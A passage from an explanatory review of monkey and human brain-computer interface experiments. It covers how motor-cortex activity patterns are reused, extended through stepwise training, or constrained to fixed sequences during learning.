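To find out whether the repertoire had changed, the group measured the distance from each pattern after learning to its fifth-nearest neighbour among the patterns before learning. They divided this by the typical distance among the old patterns and subtracted one. A score near zero means the later patterns are about as close to the old ones as the old ones are to each other. A positive score means the repertoire has shifted or expanded.

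The recorded activity changed little on this measure, as expected under reassociation. The table gives P values for the difference between each hypothesis's predictions and the recordings, so a small value is evidence against that hypothesis.

| Measure | Realignment | Rescaling | Reassociation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in repertoire | P < 10⁻¹⁰ | P < 10⁻¹⁰ | P = 0.55 |
| Link between a factor's variance and its change in push | P < 10⁻⁸ | P < 10⁻⁸ | P = 0.76 |
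| Time to reach the target | P = 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | P = 0.011 | P = 0.46 |
| Error in direction | P < 10⁻¹⁰ | P < 10⁻¹⁰ | P = 0.59 |
| Speed in each time step | P < 10⁻¹⁰ | P ≤ 0.001 | P ≤ 0.001 |

A cloud that shrinks and shifts at the same time could also score near zero, so the group also measured the variance of the activity. The variance did not change significantly along the control space of either the intuitive decoder (P = 0.19) or the changed decoder (P = 0.069). Reassociation's predictions differed significantly from the recordings in the speed of movement and in the change in variance along the changed decoder's control space (P = 0.006), although the variance error was small compared with realignment's.

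In one session, monkey J hit every target with the intuitive decoder, taking 0.88 seconds on average. In the first 50 trials with the changed decoder, he hit only 18 percent, in 3.73 seconds. At his best after learning, he again hit every target but took 1.88 seconds, about twice as long as with the intuitive decoder. Across sessions, the monkeys improved mostly by pushing the cursor in a more accurate direction, while the speed of each push hardly rose.

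Realignment would have made the monkeys much faster than they were, and rescaling would have made them slightly faster. Reassociation predicted about the times they achieved, including their failure to recover all of their skill. The group converted progress into seconds with a scale factor fitted to the trials after learning, so the predicted times are not fully independent of the outcome. However, they applied the same factor to every hypothesis, so it can't explain why reassociation predicted the times better than the others.

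As with the 2014 checks, the lack of a significant difference is weak support on its own, and some of these tests count the eight directions in a session as separate observations. The stronger evidence for reassociation is that its predictions were close to the data on several measures without being fitted to the neural activity after learning, while realignment's predictions were far off.

The monkeys kept to their old patterns even though they had a reason to try others. They were still slower than with the intuitive decoder, and faster movements would have brought the next reward sooner. Some changed decoders also suited the old repertoire less well, so the monkeys had more to gain from new patterns. Sessions with those decoders showed no more sign of realignment or rescaling than other sessions, and the repertoire changed slightly less in them (P = 0.02).

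Long practice with intuitive decoders could also have made the repertoire rigid. Monkey J had about 19 months of this practice before these sessions, while L and N had at most two or three months. Yet all three relied on reassociation, and none showed a significant trend in repertoire change over the study. Golub and colleagues acknowledge that a lifetime of arm movements could still have fixed the repertoire before the experiments began.

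### Could a smaller change explain the improvement?

Full realignment is an extreme hypothesis because it assumes that the monkey finds the best possible patterns. The monkeys may have only begun to realign. The group calculated that each cloud would need to move, on average, about 15 percent of the way from its old position to the fully realigned one to produce the observed improvement (15 percent for J, 19 for L and 11 for N).

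Such a small shift would barely alter the repertoire as a whole, so the measures above might miss it. To distinguish it from reassociation, the group compared the cloud of patterns for each direction before and after learning. Under partial realignment, the patterns for an upward movement should stay close to the old patterns for that movement. Under reassociation, they can lie much further away, among patterns the monkey previously produced for other directions. The clouds moved about as much as reassociation predicts and far more than partial realignment predicts (P < 10⁻¹⁰).

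An even more conservative strategy is subselection, in which the monkey keeps the old patterns for each movement but stops producing those that no longer work. If he used to move the cursor up with a hundred patterns and twenty of them now push it down, he drops the twenty. Matching the monkeys' improvement required removing roughly 24 percent of the patterns for monkey J, 15 percent for L and 32 percent for N. Subselection requires each movement's cloud of patterns to shrink within its old boundaries. In the recordings, the clouds instead took in patterns from other movements, and the difference was again highly significant (P < 10⁻¹⁰).

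The data showed a small sign of realignment. The monkeys tended to gain more speed in reaching the targets in sessions where variance along the changed decoder's control space rose more. This relationship was weak but had the same direction in all three animals (P = 0.05 for J, 0.25 for L and 0.02 for N). Golub and colleagues suggest that realignment may occur alongside reassociation but much more slowly, becoming important only over days or weeks.

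### A tighter limit than the manifold

The 2014 results suggested that a monkey could quickly learn to use activity anywhere in the manifold. The later analysis indicates that, within an hour or two, his activity mostly stays in the bounded part of the manifold that it already occupied. The monkey can therefore remain slow even with a decoder that lies entirely inside the manifold, because his repertoire contains few activity patterns that drive the decoder strongly.

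A fixed repertoire could also partly explain why monkeys struggle with outside-manifold decoders. A monkey that can only reuse old patterns will do badly with any decoder, inside or outside the manifold, that those patterns drive weakly or in too few directions. Golub and colleagues did not test this because they left out the outside-manifold sessions. Their result does suggest that the repertoire describes the limit on learning more closely than the manifold, which is a convenient approximation.

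Reassociation is also a clue to where in the brain the learning occurs. If the connections among neurons in motor cortex had changed, the neurons would probably have begun to vary together in new ways. A preserved repertoire is more consistent with a change in the signals that motor cortex receives from other areas, which would evoke existing patterns at different times. Golub and colleagues favour this explanation but say they can't confirm it because they recorded only from motor cortex.

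### Activity that does not move the cursor

The repertoire is a set of patterns and does not specify how often a monkey produces each one. Researchers call activity along the decoder's control space output-potent. They call activity along the manifold's other eight dimensions output-null because it does not move the cursor. The task therefore does not constrain which output-null activity a monkey produces.

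Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints on neural redundancy*, asked how monkeys make this choice. They used sessions in which three monkeys first controlled the cursor with an intuitive decoder and then learned a within-manifold one. They tried to predict the output-null activity under the second decoder, once performance had levelled off, from everything recorded with the first decoder but only the output-potent activity from the second. They sorted the time steps by the direction in which the activity pushed the cursor and compared the predicted and observed distributions in each of the eight output-null dimensions.

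Two of the hypotheses came from research on muscles, where many combinations of muscle activity can produce the same arm movement. People tend to choose combinations that use little energy. Neurons also spend energy when they fire, so a monkey might choose the pattern with the fewest spikes. This prediction failed badly, with an average error of 73.2 percent on a scale from 0 percent (a perfect match) to 100 percent (a complete mismatch).

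People also tend to control only the aspects of muscle activity that affect the task and let the rest vary. If motor cortex worked this way, output-null activity would vary independently of the cursor's movement. Hennig and colleagues tested two versions of this idea. In one, any output-null activity within the normal firing range was equally likely. In the other, it was drawn at random from all the activity the monkey had produced with the first decoder. Neither version predicted the recordings accurately.

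The predictions became accurate when the group assumed that output-null and output-potent activity were coupled. In one version of this hypothesis, they took each pattern of output-potent activity under the second decoder and looked up which output-null activity had accompanied it while the monkey used the first. They assumed that the same combinations would recur with the same frequencies.

Suppose that a monkey usually raises factor 5 whenever he raises factor 2. If a new decoder uses factor 2 and ignores factor 5, he has no reason to keep raising both, but he still does. He can't easily produce only the useful part of a pattern. This claim is stronger than the claim that his repertoire is preserved, because a monkey could stay within his repertoire and still choose freely among the patterns that move the cursor in the same way.

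Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain uses output-null dimensions to prepare a movement without starting it, or to keep noise away from the muscles. The coupling between output-null and output-potent activity doesn't rule this out, but it limits how freely a population can compute in output-null dimensions while its output-potent activity does something else.

### What remains when the old decoder returns

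Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, tested whether the monkeys' neural activity returned to what it had been at the start of the day when the intuitive decoder was restored in the washout block. They analysed 43 sessions with at least 100 washout trials (22 from J, 12 from N and 9 from L). The monkeys had completed an average of about 700 trials with the changed decoder. The analysis excluded the first 50 washout trials to let performance settle.

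Losey and colleagues used the same three monkeys and much of the same data as before. They note that earlier studies by the group, including the two from 2018, had already analysed the baseline and learning blocks of these sessions, and that only the washout activity was new. Because the studies examine different aspects of the same learning in the same animals, their agreement is not independent replication.

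Neural activity during the washout differed clearly from the baseline, even for the same target and decoder (P < 10⁻¹⁰). This alone does not show that the monkey had retained anything, since neural activity also drifts for unrelated reasons, such as changes in arousal. Losey and colleagues mention engagement as another possible cause. *Learning is shaped by abrupt changes in neural engagement* (Hennig, Oby and colleagues, 2021), which they cite, describes sudden changes in monkeys' engagement that helped them with some targets and hindered them with others. Some changes in performance during a session may therefore reflect the animal's state more than what he has learned.

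To separate learning from drift, Losey and colleagues calculated how well the washout activity would have worked with the changed decoder, which no longer controlled the cursor. They used the same progress score as before and subtracted the progress that the baseline activity would have made. They call a positive difference a memory trace.

In the earlier example with two factors, the intuitive decoder uses factor 1 and the changed one uses factor 2. Suppose at baseline the monkey moves the cursor right with the pattern (2, 0). After learning the changed decoder and returning to the intuitive one, he uses (2, 0.5). The cursor moves as before, since factor 1 is still 2. With the changed decoder, the new pattern would move the cursor right at 0.5, whereas the old one would not move it. The memory trace is 0.5, and it lies entirely in a dimension that is output-null for the intuitive decoder.

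The average trace was positive across the 344 combinations of session and target (P = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸) and across the 43 session averages (P = 4.3 × 10⁻⁵). Only 218 of the 344 combinations (63 percent) showed a trace. Monkeys J and N each had a significant trace on average, but L did not (P = 0.61). L had also learned less, and in all three animals the trace tended to be larger for targets where the monkey had learned more. The amount of learning accounted for 25 percent of the variation in trace size in J, 29 percent in N and 13 percent in L.

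Changes in the electrodes' signals are an unlikely explanation. To a first approximation, they would shift all the activity in one direction. With a linear decoder, a shift that pushes the cursor towards one target pushes it away from the opposite one. The effects should therefore roughly cancel when averaged over the eight targets, but the session averages were positive.

In the 22 sessions with at least 300 washout trials, the trace was still present after the first 200 (P = 9.7 × 10⁻⁸). It did not seem to impair performance on the familiar task. The monkeys were usually somewhat slower in the washout than at baseline, perhaps because they were tired or no longer thirsty. But for the 48 targets they reached at least as quickly as at baseline, the trace was larger than for the other 296 (P = 0.0025).

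Any positive trace lay mainly in dimensions that were output-null for the intuitive decoder, as in the example. Its output-potent part did not differ significantly from zero (P = 0.17). This explains how a monkey can retain part of what he has learned without disturbing a skill he already has. Learning did change the output-null activity that accompanied a familiar movement, so the coupling between output-potent and output-null activity is not completely rigid.

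This is consistent with the finding of a fixed repertoire, because a monkey can change the average pattern for one movement by using some of his existing patterns more often and others less. In the example, (2, 0) and (2, 0.5) could both belong to the repertoire from the start.

During the washout, the monkeys found a new way to use the old decoder rather than simply undoing their learning. Undoing it would have sent the average activity for each target back along the same path, at 180 degrees to the direction of learning. The measured angles were smaller, even after the group allowed for noise (P < 10⁻¹⁰), and exceeded 170 degrees for only 14 of the 344 combinations. Losey and colleagues suggest that the trace could give an animal a head start when it uses the changed decoder again, but they could not test this because the sessions ended with the washout.

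## Learning outside the manifold over several days

In the experiments described so far, a monkey practised each changed decoder for an hour or two and got a different one at the next session. Sadtler and colleagues suspected that longer practice could make an outside-manifold decoder usable, and a Berkeley monkey had already mastered an arbitrary decoder over several days. In 2019 Emily Oby and colleagues at Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon reported that monkeys can learn outside-manifold decoders if the experimenters keep the same decoder for a week or more and introduce it in steps. By the end, the monkeys produced activity patterns that the group had not seen before training.

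### Approaching the decoder in steps

The animals were monkeys L and N from the earlier studies. A patent application for the training method, *Method of Incremental Training to Create New Patterns of Physiological Control Signals* (2021), describes the experiments in detail. The group recorded about 90 units in monkey L and 93 in monkey N, estimated a ten-dimensional manifold on the first day, and shuffled the units to make a decoder partly outside it, as in 2014. They set the voltage thresholds on the first day and kept them fixed so that the problem stayed the same from day to day.

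Between the intuitive decoder M₂ and the outside-manifold decoder M, the group inserted a series of mixtures:

Mₐ = (1 − a/5) M₂ + (a/5) M, with a = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5

In the earlier example with three units, the intuitive decoder has weights (1, 0, 1)/√2 and the outside-manifold decoder has weights (1, 1, 0)/√2. At step a, the mixture is (1, a/5, 1 − a/5)/√2, so each step moves a little weight from unit 3 to unit 2. The monkey can already move the cursor fairly well at step 1, and the reward for separating units 1 and 3 grows gradually.

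Monkey N tried the full decoder on day 1 and for 40 more trials on day 2, then dropped back to step 1. He moved up a step when he had hit at least 80 percent of the targets over 40 trials and his times seemed to have levelled off. On later days he usually started at step 3. Once he reached the full decoder, he practised it for another two or three days. Monkey L was more likely to give up when the task was hard, so the experimenters moved him up by their own judgement. They added the half step at 4.5 to keep the animals willing to try.

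To separate the effect of the steps from the effect of time, the group also ran some experiments with only one of them and others with neither.

| Training with an outside-manifold decoder | Monkey L | Monkey N |
|---|---|---|
| Several days, in steps | 9 experiments (7 to 16 days each) | 6 experiments (6 to 11 days each) |
| Several days, full decoder throughout | 6 experiments (3 to 7 days each) | 5 experiments (5 days each) |
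| One day, in steps | 12 experiments | 15 experiments |
| One day, full decoder throughout | 13 experiments | 8 experiments |

Each monkey also had 11 single-day experiments with within-manifold decoders. The application's table lists 3 experiments in monkey N's last category, but the stated total of 45 requires 8.

### How much the monkeys learned

The group again scored learning as the share of lost performance that the monkey regained, but measured performance by the reward rate, the number of successful trials per unit of time:

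amount of learning = (R − R₁) / (R₀ − R₁)

R₀ is the rate with the intuitive decoder, R₁ the rate when the full outside-manifold decoder first appears, and R the rate in a later run of 40 trials.

When trained in steps over several days, both monkeys improved gradually, with dips and rebounds. The group attributes the unevenness to some mixture of normal skill learning, changing motivation and unstable recordings. Training with the full decoder for several days, without steps, produced inconsistent learning. Going through all the steps in one day was not effective either.

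The comparison doesn't fully separate the benefit of the steps from that of more practice. The experiments with steps lasted 6 to 16 days, compared with 3 to 7 days without them. Extra time on the full decoder is unlikely to explain the benefit, since monkey L practised it for 4.5 days on average with or without steps, and monkey N spent fewer days on it with steps than without. But the steps gave both animals additional days of related practice, and probably more juice rewards, which may have kept them trying.

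Each score comes from the best 40 trials on the best day, so a longer experiment has more chances of a lucky run. This bias probably explains little of the result, because the group found qualitatively similar results when they used only the first day with the full decoder after the steps, or only the last day. The two animals' successes are not quite comparable, because monkey N had to bring the cursor within 35 millimetres of the target's centre and monkey L within 14.

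Gradual steps may help because each new decoder still overlaps with the activity patterns the population can currently produce. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* uses three intermediate decoders to test this idea in a simulated network.

### Finding patterns the monkeys had not used before

Golub and colleagues had looked for new patterns by measuring distances between points in the ten-dimensional manifold. This works less well in 90 dimensions, because even thousands of recorded patterns leave most of the space empty. Oby's group therefore looked only at the two dimensions that moved the cursor.

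They took the patterns each monkey had produced with the intuitive decoder on the first day, and calculated the velocity each would have given with the outside-manifold decoder:

v = Mu + m₀

Here u is the list of spike counts and m₀ is a constant in the decoder. The group left out the velocity carried over from the previous time step, so v depends only on the current pattern. Each pattern then becomes a point on a plane. They discarded the outermost 5 percent of the points, drew the smallest convex polygon that enclosed the rest, and called its edge the speed limit.

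The decoder is a fixed rule, so the same pattern always gives the same velocity. Suppose the old patterns could push the cursor upwards at no more than 20 millimetres per second. If the monkey later pushes it upwards at 30, he must be using a new pattern. The researchers counted a pattern as new if it moved the cursor faster than any old pattern would have in the same direction. They reported the new patterns as a percentage of all the patterns in the successful trials of that day's best 40-trial run.

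This percentage rose significantly over the days, and the monkeys exceeded the speed limit for many targets. The test misses any new pattern that happens to give an ordinary velocity. It can also count old patterns as new, because the group had discarded 5 percent of the old points, which left some old patterns beyond the limit. A monkey could therefore have raised the percentage by producing these old patterns more often. In that case, the points should have stayed about as far outside the polygon as before, but they moved further out with practice. The results were also consistent when the group discarded 2 percent of the points, or none.

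"New" here means absent from roughly 200 trials with the intuitive decoder. In Neuroscience News' *Researchers discover how the brain changes when mastering a new skill*, Aaron Batista, one of the project's leaders, makes the stronger claim that the group knew "by construction" that the monkeys lacked the necessary patterns at the start. The speed limit shows only that the monkeys had not used them in this task. When reaching, climbing and scratching, the monkeys have probably used their motor cortex in ways those trials did not sample, and some of the new patterns may have come from that activity.

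Unstable electrodes could also make old activity look new. But as with the memory trace, a constant change in their signals would not easily produce faster movements towards many different targets.

### Whether the new patterns caused the improvement

Carnegie Mellon University's *Brain changes when mastering new skills* describes the finding as a causal link between the new patterns and the new ability. Part of that claim is secure, because the decoder turns each pattern directly into a push on the cursor, so a pattern that pushes the cursor quickly towards the target helps it get there.

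It's harder to say how much of the improvement came from new patterns and how much from better use of old ones. For each day of practice, the group compared how far the patterns lay beyond the speed limit with how much progress towards the target had improved since day 1. The correlation was 0.40 (P = 0.0002), so one measure accounts for about 16 percent of the variation in the other. The two measures are also related by definition, because both come from the same velocities and a strong push towards the target raises both.

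The speed limit is better evidence, because the old patterns would not have produced the fastest movements seen after training. But a monkey can also hit a target slowly. One could estimate what the new patterns contributed by capping every push in the recorded trials at the old speed limit and calculating how many targets the cursor would still have reached. The result would be only approximate, because a monkey watching a slower cursor would have behaved differently.

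### New patterns inside and outside the manifold

A new pattern can still lie inside the manifold, as under the realignment hypothesis, in which case firing rates change but the correlations between units do not. To measure how much the monkeys relied on each kind of change, *Method of Incremental Training to Create New Patterns of Physiological Control Signals* splits each pattern into two parts. The inside part is

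ũ = UUᵀu

where the columns of U are ten perpendicular directions of length one that span the manifold. The group calculated the progress that ũ alone would have made and attributed the rest of the progress to the outside part.

In the earlier three-unit example, the outside-manifold decoder reads (1, 1, 0)/√2, and the smallest change that restored a speed of 1 gave the pattern (1.06, 0.35, 0.71). Units 1 and 3 differ, so this pattern is off the manifold. The part inside the manifold replaces both values with their average, giving (0.88, 0.35, 0.88), which would move the cursor at a speed of 0.875. The part outside it adds the remaining 0.125. An animal could therefore improve a great deal with an outside-manifold decoder while hardly changing how its neurons vary together.

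The monkeys used both the inside and outside parts. On the last day of one experiment, most of the progress came from the inside part for some new patterns and from the outside part for others. For many targets, the outside part's contribution, averaged over all the patterns for that target, increased between the first day and later ones. These averages are more informative than single patterns because the units' private variability sometimes helps the cursor by chance, and such effects should largely cancel in an average. A consistent increase suggests that the units had begun to vary together in a new way. For some targets, one part pushed the cursor the wrong way and the other more than compensated.

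The recordings can't show what changed in the brain to make this possible. The researchers suspect new connections between neurons. Chang, Perich and colleagues also say only that the connections may have to change (*De novo motor learning creates structure in neural activity that shapes adaptation*).

### Other experiments with a constant decoder

This makes the Berkeley experiment with a shuffled decoder look less anomalous. IEEE Spectrum's *monkeys control computer with thought* reports that learning took about three days, so the result doesn't conflict with the failures to learn in a single session. The decoder was shuffled by reassigning weights among neurons, and the same operation creates outside-manifold perturbations, so it probably lay partly outside the manifold. It may have been easier to learn than the Pittsburgh decoders because it used only 41 neurons. If the shared activity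 of those neurons also had about ten dimensions, a random direction would have on average 10/41, or 24 percent, of its squared length in the manifold, compared with 11 percent for 90 units.

Animals can retain what they learn this way without losing earlier skills. According to the review *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces*, a monkey in Ganguly and Carmena's study learned a second decoder without getting worse at the first. The experimenters could then switch between decoders, and the monkey needed only a change in the cursor's colour to know which one was in use.

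Long practice can improve control without adding new activity patterns. Zippi, You and colleagues (2022), in *Selective modulation of cortical population dynamics during neuroprosthetic skill learning*, associate learning with increasingly coordinated activity among the direct neurons, which feed the decoder. In some experiments with a constant decoder, the main shared dimensions stay much the same for many days while the total variability falls, so a growing fraction of the activity lies in the existing manifold. The same animal can also learn at two speeds. When experimenters rotate the directions in which some neurons push the cursor and keep that decoder for weeks, errors in direction level off within the first day. A slower improvement follows, accompanied by a different kind of neural change.

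### New patterns during fast learning

The BCI results so far suggest that monkeys reuse old neural patterns over hours and develop new ones over days. Arm movements don't follow this timing, as Sun, O'Shea and colleagues (2022) found new patterns within a single session in *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*.

Two monkeys, U and V, reached for targets while holding a robotic device. For one of 12 targets, the device pushed the hand sideways with a force proportional to the hand's speed, called a curl field. The monkeys learned to push back and reach straight in fewer than 200 trials. On some later trials, the device held the hand to a straight line and measured how hard the monkey pushed sideways. These measurements showed that the learning had spread mainly to targets within about 45 degrees of the trained one.

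Each trial included a delay in which the monkey could see the target but had to wait for a signal to move. The group analysed this preparatory activity, recorded in primary motor cortex and the neighbouring dorsal premotor cortex. They found a plane in neural space where the activity predicted the force the hand was about to exert. In this plane, the activity for the trained target moved towards the activity previously associated with the neighbouring target on the side that opposed the push. This is much like the reassociation that Golub and colleagues found.

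The activity for all 12 targets shifted together along another direction, perpendicular to that plane, even for targets far from the trained one, where the monkey's movements had hardly changed. By the repertoire measure from Golub's study, the patterns were new for both near and far targets.

Exposure to force alone did not produce the shift. The repertoire stayed the same when the device gave random pushes of similar strength, which the monkeys could not learn to anticipate. The evidence ruling out muscle activity is less certain. Sun and colleagues describe muscle activity during the delay as flat and about equal across blocks, but in their example session the biceps changed significantly (P < 0.0001), though the other five muscles did not. They also tested other explanations, including stiffness and posture, and none accounted for the shift.

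The shift seems to be connected with memory. It persisted after the curl field was removed and the monkeys had returned to their usual reaches, and the monkeys learned the same field faster the second time. Opposite fields at the same target shifted the activity in nearly opposite directions, while fields at targets 90 degrees apart shifted it in nearly perpendicular directions. Sun and colleagues suggest that the shift labels each memory and keeps it separate from others. They did not alter the shift to test whether the memory suffered, so this evidence is correlational. Losey and colleagues also found a change that persisted after BCI learning, but theirs made the activity better suited to the learned decoder, and they could calculate that improvement directly.

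The force-field result shows that fast learning can produce new activity patterns, but it doesn't contradict the 2014 result. Sun and colleagues showed that the shift was at right angles to a two-dimensional plane, whereas the manifold in the BCI studies had ten dimensions. The shifted activity could therefore be in a previously unused part of such a manifold, or outside it.

A uniform shift would also do little to help the animal learn a changed decoder, because it would push the cursor the same way for every target, helping with some and hurting with the opposite ones. To master an outside-manifold decoder, the animal needs different changes for different targets, and these could take much longer to develop than a uniform shift.

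The tasks also differed. In the force-field study, the monkeys planned a movement during a delay, then felt the device push on their arm. The shift appeared only in the preparatory activity, and activity during movement changed mainly for the trained target and its neighbours. In the BCI studies, the monkeys barely moved their arms, saw their errors on a screen, and got no separate cue to move.

Sun and colleagues also examined a task with rotated visual feedback, in which the monkeys had to aim in a different direction to reach the target. The monkeys learned this quickly too, but by reassociation, with no detectable change in repertoire, so speed alone doesn't explain when new patterns appear. A curl field demands new muscle forces, whereas monkeys can overcome a rotated display by choosing another familiar movement. Whether old patterns suffice for the task may matter as much as how long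 the animal practises.

Chang and colleagues summarise the BCI findings by saying that learning takes minutes or hours inside the manifold and several days outside it. For two monkeys with well-chosen decoders and patient training, this fairly describes a limit on how quickly and easily an animal learns. The multi-day results show that the manifold's edge is not a permanent boundary. They don't show that practice can produce every possible activity pattern, because the decoders were always partly inside the manifold, and even with those the monkeys did not learn consistently without the intermediate steps.

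## Attempts to make activity run in a different order

The experiments described so far concern which activity patterns a monkey can produce, not the order in which it produces them. Factor analysis treats every time bin as a separate observation, so shuffling the bins of a recording would not change the manifold or the repertoire. Real activity has a definite order, though, and tends to take a similar path through neural space each time an animal makes the same movement. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), Oby, Alan Degenhart and colleagues tested whether monkeys could change this order when rewarded for doing so.

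### Why a path might run only one way

The idea that they might not be able to comes from network models. Pecchia, in *The one-way paths of neural population activity*, credits it to John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In these models, the connections among neurons determine how activity at one moment leads to activity at the next, so the network runs through the same sequences again and again. In symbols:

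dr/dt = h(r) + u

Here r is the list of firing rates, h(r) is the change that the network's own connections produce, and u is the input from elsewhere. If u is negligible, the network is autonomous, meaning its present state alone determines what happens next. It can then pass through any given state in only one direction, because h(r) has only one value for each r.

Suppose a population has two factors, x and y, and its connections move the activity in a clockwise circle:

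dx/dt = ωy and dy/dt = −ωx

The constant ω sets the speed. The activity starts at state A, (−1, 0), and moves over the top of the circle, through (0, 1), to state B, (1, 0). It returns to A along the bottom, through (0, −1).

To go from B to A over the top, the monkey's activity has to move left at speed ω at (0, 1), where the connections move it right at speed ω. The input there must be (−2ω, 0), half to cancel the effect of the connections and half to move the activity left. In general, following a path backwards at its normal speed takes an input of −2h(r), which must change as the activity moves. A monkey that can't produce such an input can follow the path in only one direction, even though it has visited every state on the path many times. Controllability describes how much input a network needs to take a particular route, and later simulations examine it.

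### Two views of the same activity

The group recorded from motor cortex, reduced the activity to a few factors, and showed the monkey the current state of the neural population as the position of a cursor in two dimensions. In the 2014 experiment, activity had set the cursor's velocity. With the position display, the cursor's path on the screen showed the path of the activity through neural space.

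A two-dimensional view of neural activity shows only part of it, and which part depends on the angle. Oby and colleagues used two views. In one, movements between a pair of targets looked alike in both directions, while in the other the outward and return movements followed separate paths.

Adding a third factor, z, to the example shows how both can be true of the same activity. On a screen that displays x and z, the cursor moves from A to B along a straight line and returns along the same line, as if the activity could run either way. This view hides the circle because the upper and lower arcs differ only in y. A screen that displays x and y shows the loop. The middle of the straight line corresponds to two states, (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the population passes through one on the way out and the other on the way back.

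The second view lets an experimenter set a task that can't be set in the first. The group rewarded the monkeys for following the normal path between the two targets in reverse, which in the example means returning from B to A over the top. A later task narrowed the permitted route so that the usual arc no longer earned the reward. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) mentions that the monkeys were challenged to move the cursor sideways from the natural path as well as backwards along it.

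The monkeys could not make their neural activity depart from its usual sequences, even though they saw where it was going and had a reason to redirect it. Aaron Batista told the University of Pittsburgh that deviating was "nearly impossible" for them, which does not rule out small changes.

### What feedback and reward add

As with missing patterns, recordings alone can't show whether the order of activity is fixed or merely useful. An arm has to speed up before it slows down, and its muscles have to pull in a certain sequence, so motor cortex might follow the same paths every day only because the arm requires it.

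The BCI removes that requirement. The cursor has no weight and isn't moved by muscles, and the monkey sees its own activity on the screen and earns juice by changing it. The reversed path is also a better test than an outside-manifold decoder in one respect, because the monkey has just produced every state along it while moving the other way. A lack of suitable patterns therefore can't explain the failure.

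Other explanations remain possible. One is that visual feedback arrives late. A Caltech group recorded from the motor cortex of two paralysed people during cursor control, and activity began to respond 139 milliseconds after the start of a trial in one man and roughly 280 in the other. If a neural path takes only a few hundred milliseconds, most of it is over before the monkey can react, so the monkey has to learn from one trial to the next rather than steer along the way. It can learn from this feedback that a path was wrong, but not how to produce the right one. A monkey that fails repeatedly may also stop exploring, as in the 2014 experiment.

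In what the universities describe as a causal test, the group changed what the monkeys saw and what earned a reward, but did not alter the connections between neurons. The monkeys' failure is good evidence that they could not reorder their neural activity under these conditions. The explanation that the wiring of motor cortex prevented them is an inference from that failure.

Oby and colleagues also did not test whether monkeys could learn to run a path backwards over weeks of practice. The University of Pittsburgh says that the monkeys failed "even after extended practice", but in Pecchia's account Byron Yu, who led the project with Batista, says more exactly that the sequences are obligatory "on a one-to-two-hour timescale". He adds that if they could change, the animal would presumably have learned a new skill. The stepwise training that worked for outside-manifold decoders would suit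 this problem. For instance, experimenters could ask the monkey to flatten its usual arc a little more each day before asking it to cross to the other side.

Amy Orsborn's commentary in *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (2025), also emphasizes speed. It compares the result to a tennis player whose serve stops improving despite hours of practice, and concludes that patterns of activity over time "cannot change rapidly". Orsborn suggests that these patterns may both reflect and constrain how the brain computes. A network that makes a decision or times a movement by running through a sequence would be of little use if the sequence were easy to scramble.

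### States and routes

An animal may therefore be able to reach a state by one route but not by another. The manifold and the repertoire are both sets of states, so knowing them would not have been enough to predict that a monkey can go from A through (0, 1) to B but not from B through (0, 1) to A.

The order of patterns matters more for some decoders than for others. In the 2014 task, the monkey could reach a target by repeatedly producing one suitable pattern, so order mattered little. A device that responds to the position of the population state, or that needs a precise series of commands, could be hard to learn even if every pattern it uses is familiar.

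The result also limits how reassociation could work. Golub and colleagues suspect that other brain areas evoke the old patterns. If those areas could evoke any pattern at any moment, a monkey could reverse a sequence by evoking its patterns in the opposite order. Since the monkeys couldn't do this, fast learning may consist of choosing which sequence to start, or slightly changing the path of an existing one, rather than rearranging its patterns.

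### Does the order come from motor cortex or from its inputs?

The sequence could come from the input u, although the explanation so far has assumed that it comes from h(r), the effect of local connections. An input that follows the same course on every trial would produce an equally regular path even if the local connections favored no particular order. Motor cortex receives signals from the senses, the cerebellum and other cortical areas, and an array in motor cortex doesn't record any of them.

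Neural activity also follows regular paths when outside signals are clearly influencing it. Kalidindi and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, applied sudden loads that moved monkeys' arms about three centimetres before the animals corrected the displacement. Activity in motor cortex then followed rotating paths, as in the circle example, and so did activity in somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body. A loop in neural space is therefore weak evidence that the recorded area generates the loop by itself.

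Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Caltech tested the autonomous account during BCI control in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*. BMI stands for brain-machine interface, another name for a BCI. They recorded from two men, JJ and RD, who had lost the use of their hands after spinal cord injuries. The study covers 15 sessions, 3 from JJ and 12 from RD. Each man steered a cursor to one of eight targets by imagining a movement of his thumb or finger.

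The group changed how far the cursor moved for a given amount of neural activity. With the sensitive setting, JJ reached the target in 0.43 seconds on average and RD in 0.79. The computer helped slightly to keep the fast cursor on course. With the less sensitive setting, they took 1.91 and 2.07 seconds. If motor cortex were autonomous once a movement had begun, its starting state would determine everything that followed, so short and long movements should start from different states.

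The activity instead started in much the same way for short and long movements. It changed quickly when the movement began, then its rate of change fell by about 92 percent and stayed close to the resting level while the cursor was still travelling. The men were still trying during this steady phase, since the activity still indicated which target they were heading for. The activity for short and long movements differed mainly in this phase.

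The difference was modest in single neurons. During the steady phase, about 5 percent fired differently in short and long movements to a given target. Forty percent or more did so for at least one of the eight targets, which Yin and colleagues take as a sign that the input affects the population broadly. But if 5 percent of neurons differed for each target independently, 34 percent would differ for at least one, so the larger figure adds little to the smaller one. The distance between the two population states is better evidence. It was small during the burst, but in the steady phase it rose significantly above its level before the movement.

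An autonomous network could still produce such a difference if its connections had different effects in different regions of neural space. To examine this, the group fitted a model that switches between several linear rules depending on where the activity is:

xₜ₊₁ = A_z xₜ + b_z + noise

Here x is the state in a few dimensions and z identifies the rule in force. The group reasoned that an autonomous explanation would need at least three rules: one for the burst, one for the steady phase of short movements and one for the steady phase of long movements. Two rules were enough, and with three or more the model switched between them erratically from trial to trial. This argument is not decisive, because extra rules accounted for somewhat more of the change in activity, and the group preferred two largely on the basis of a consistency measure it had devised. Yin and colleagues accept that they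 have not ruled out every nonlinear autonomous system.

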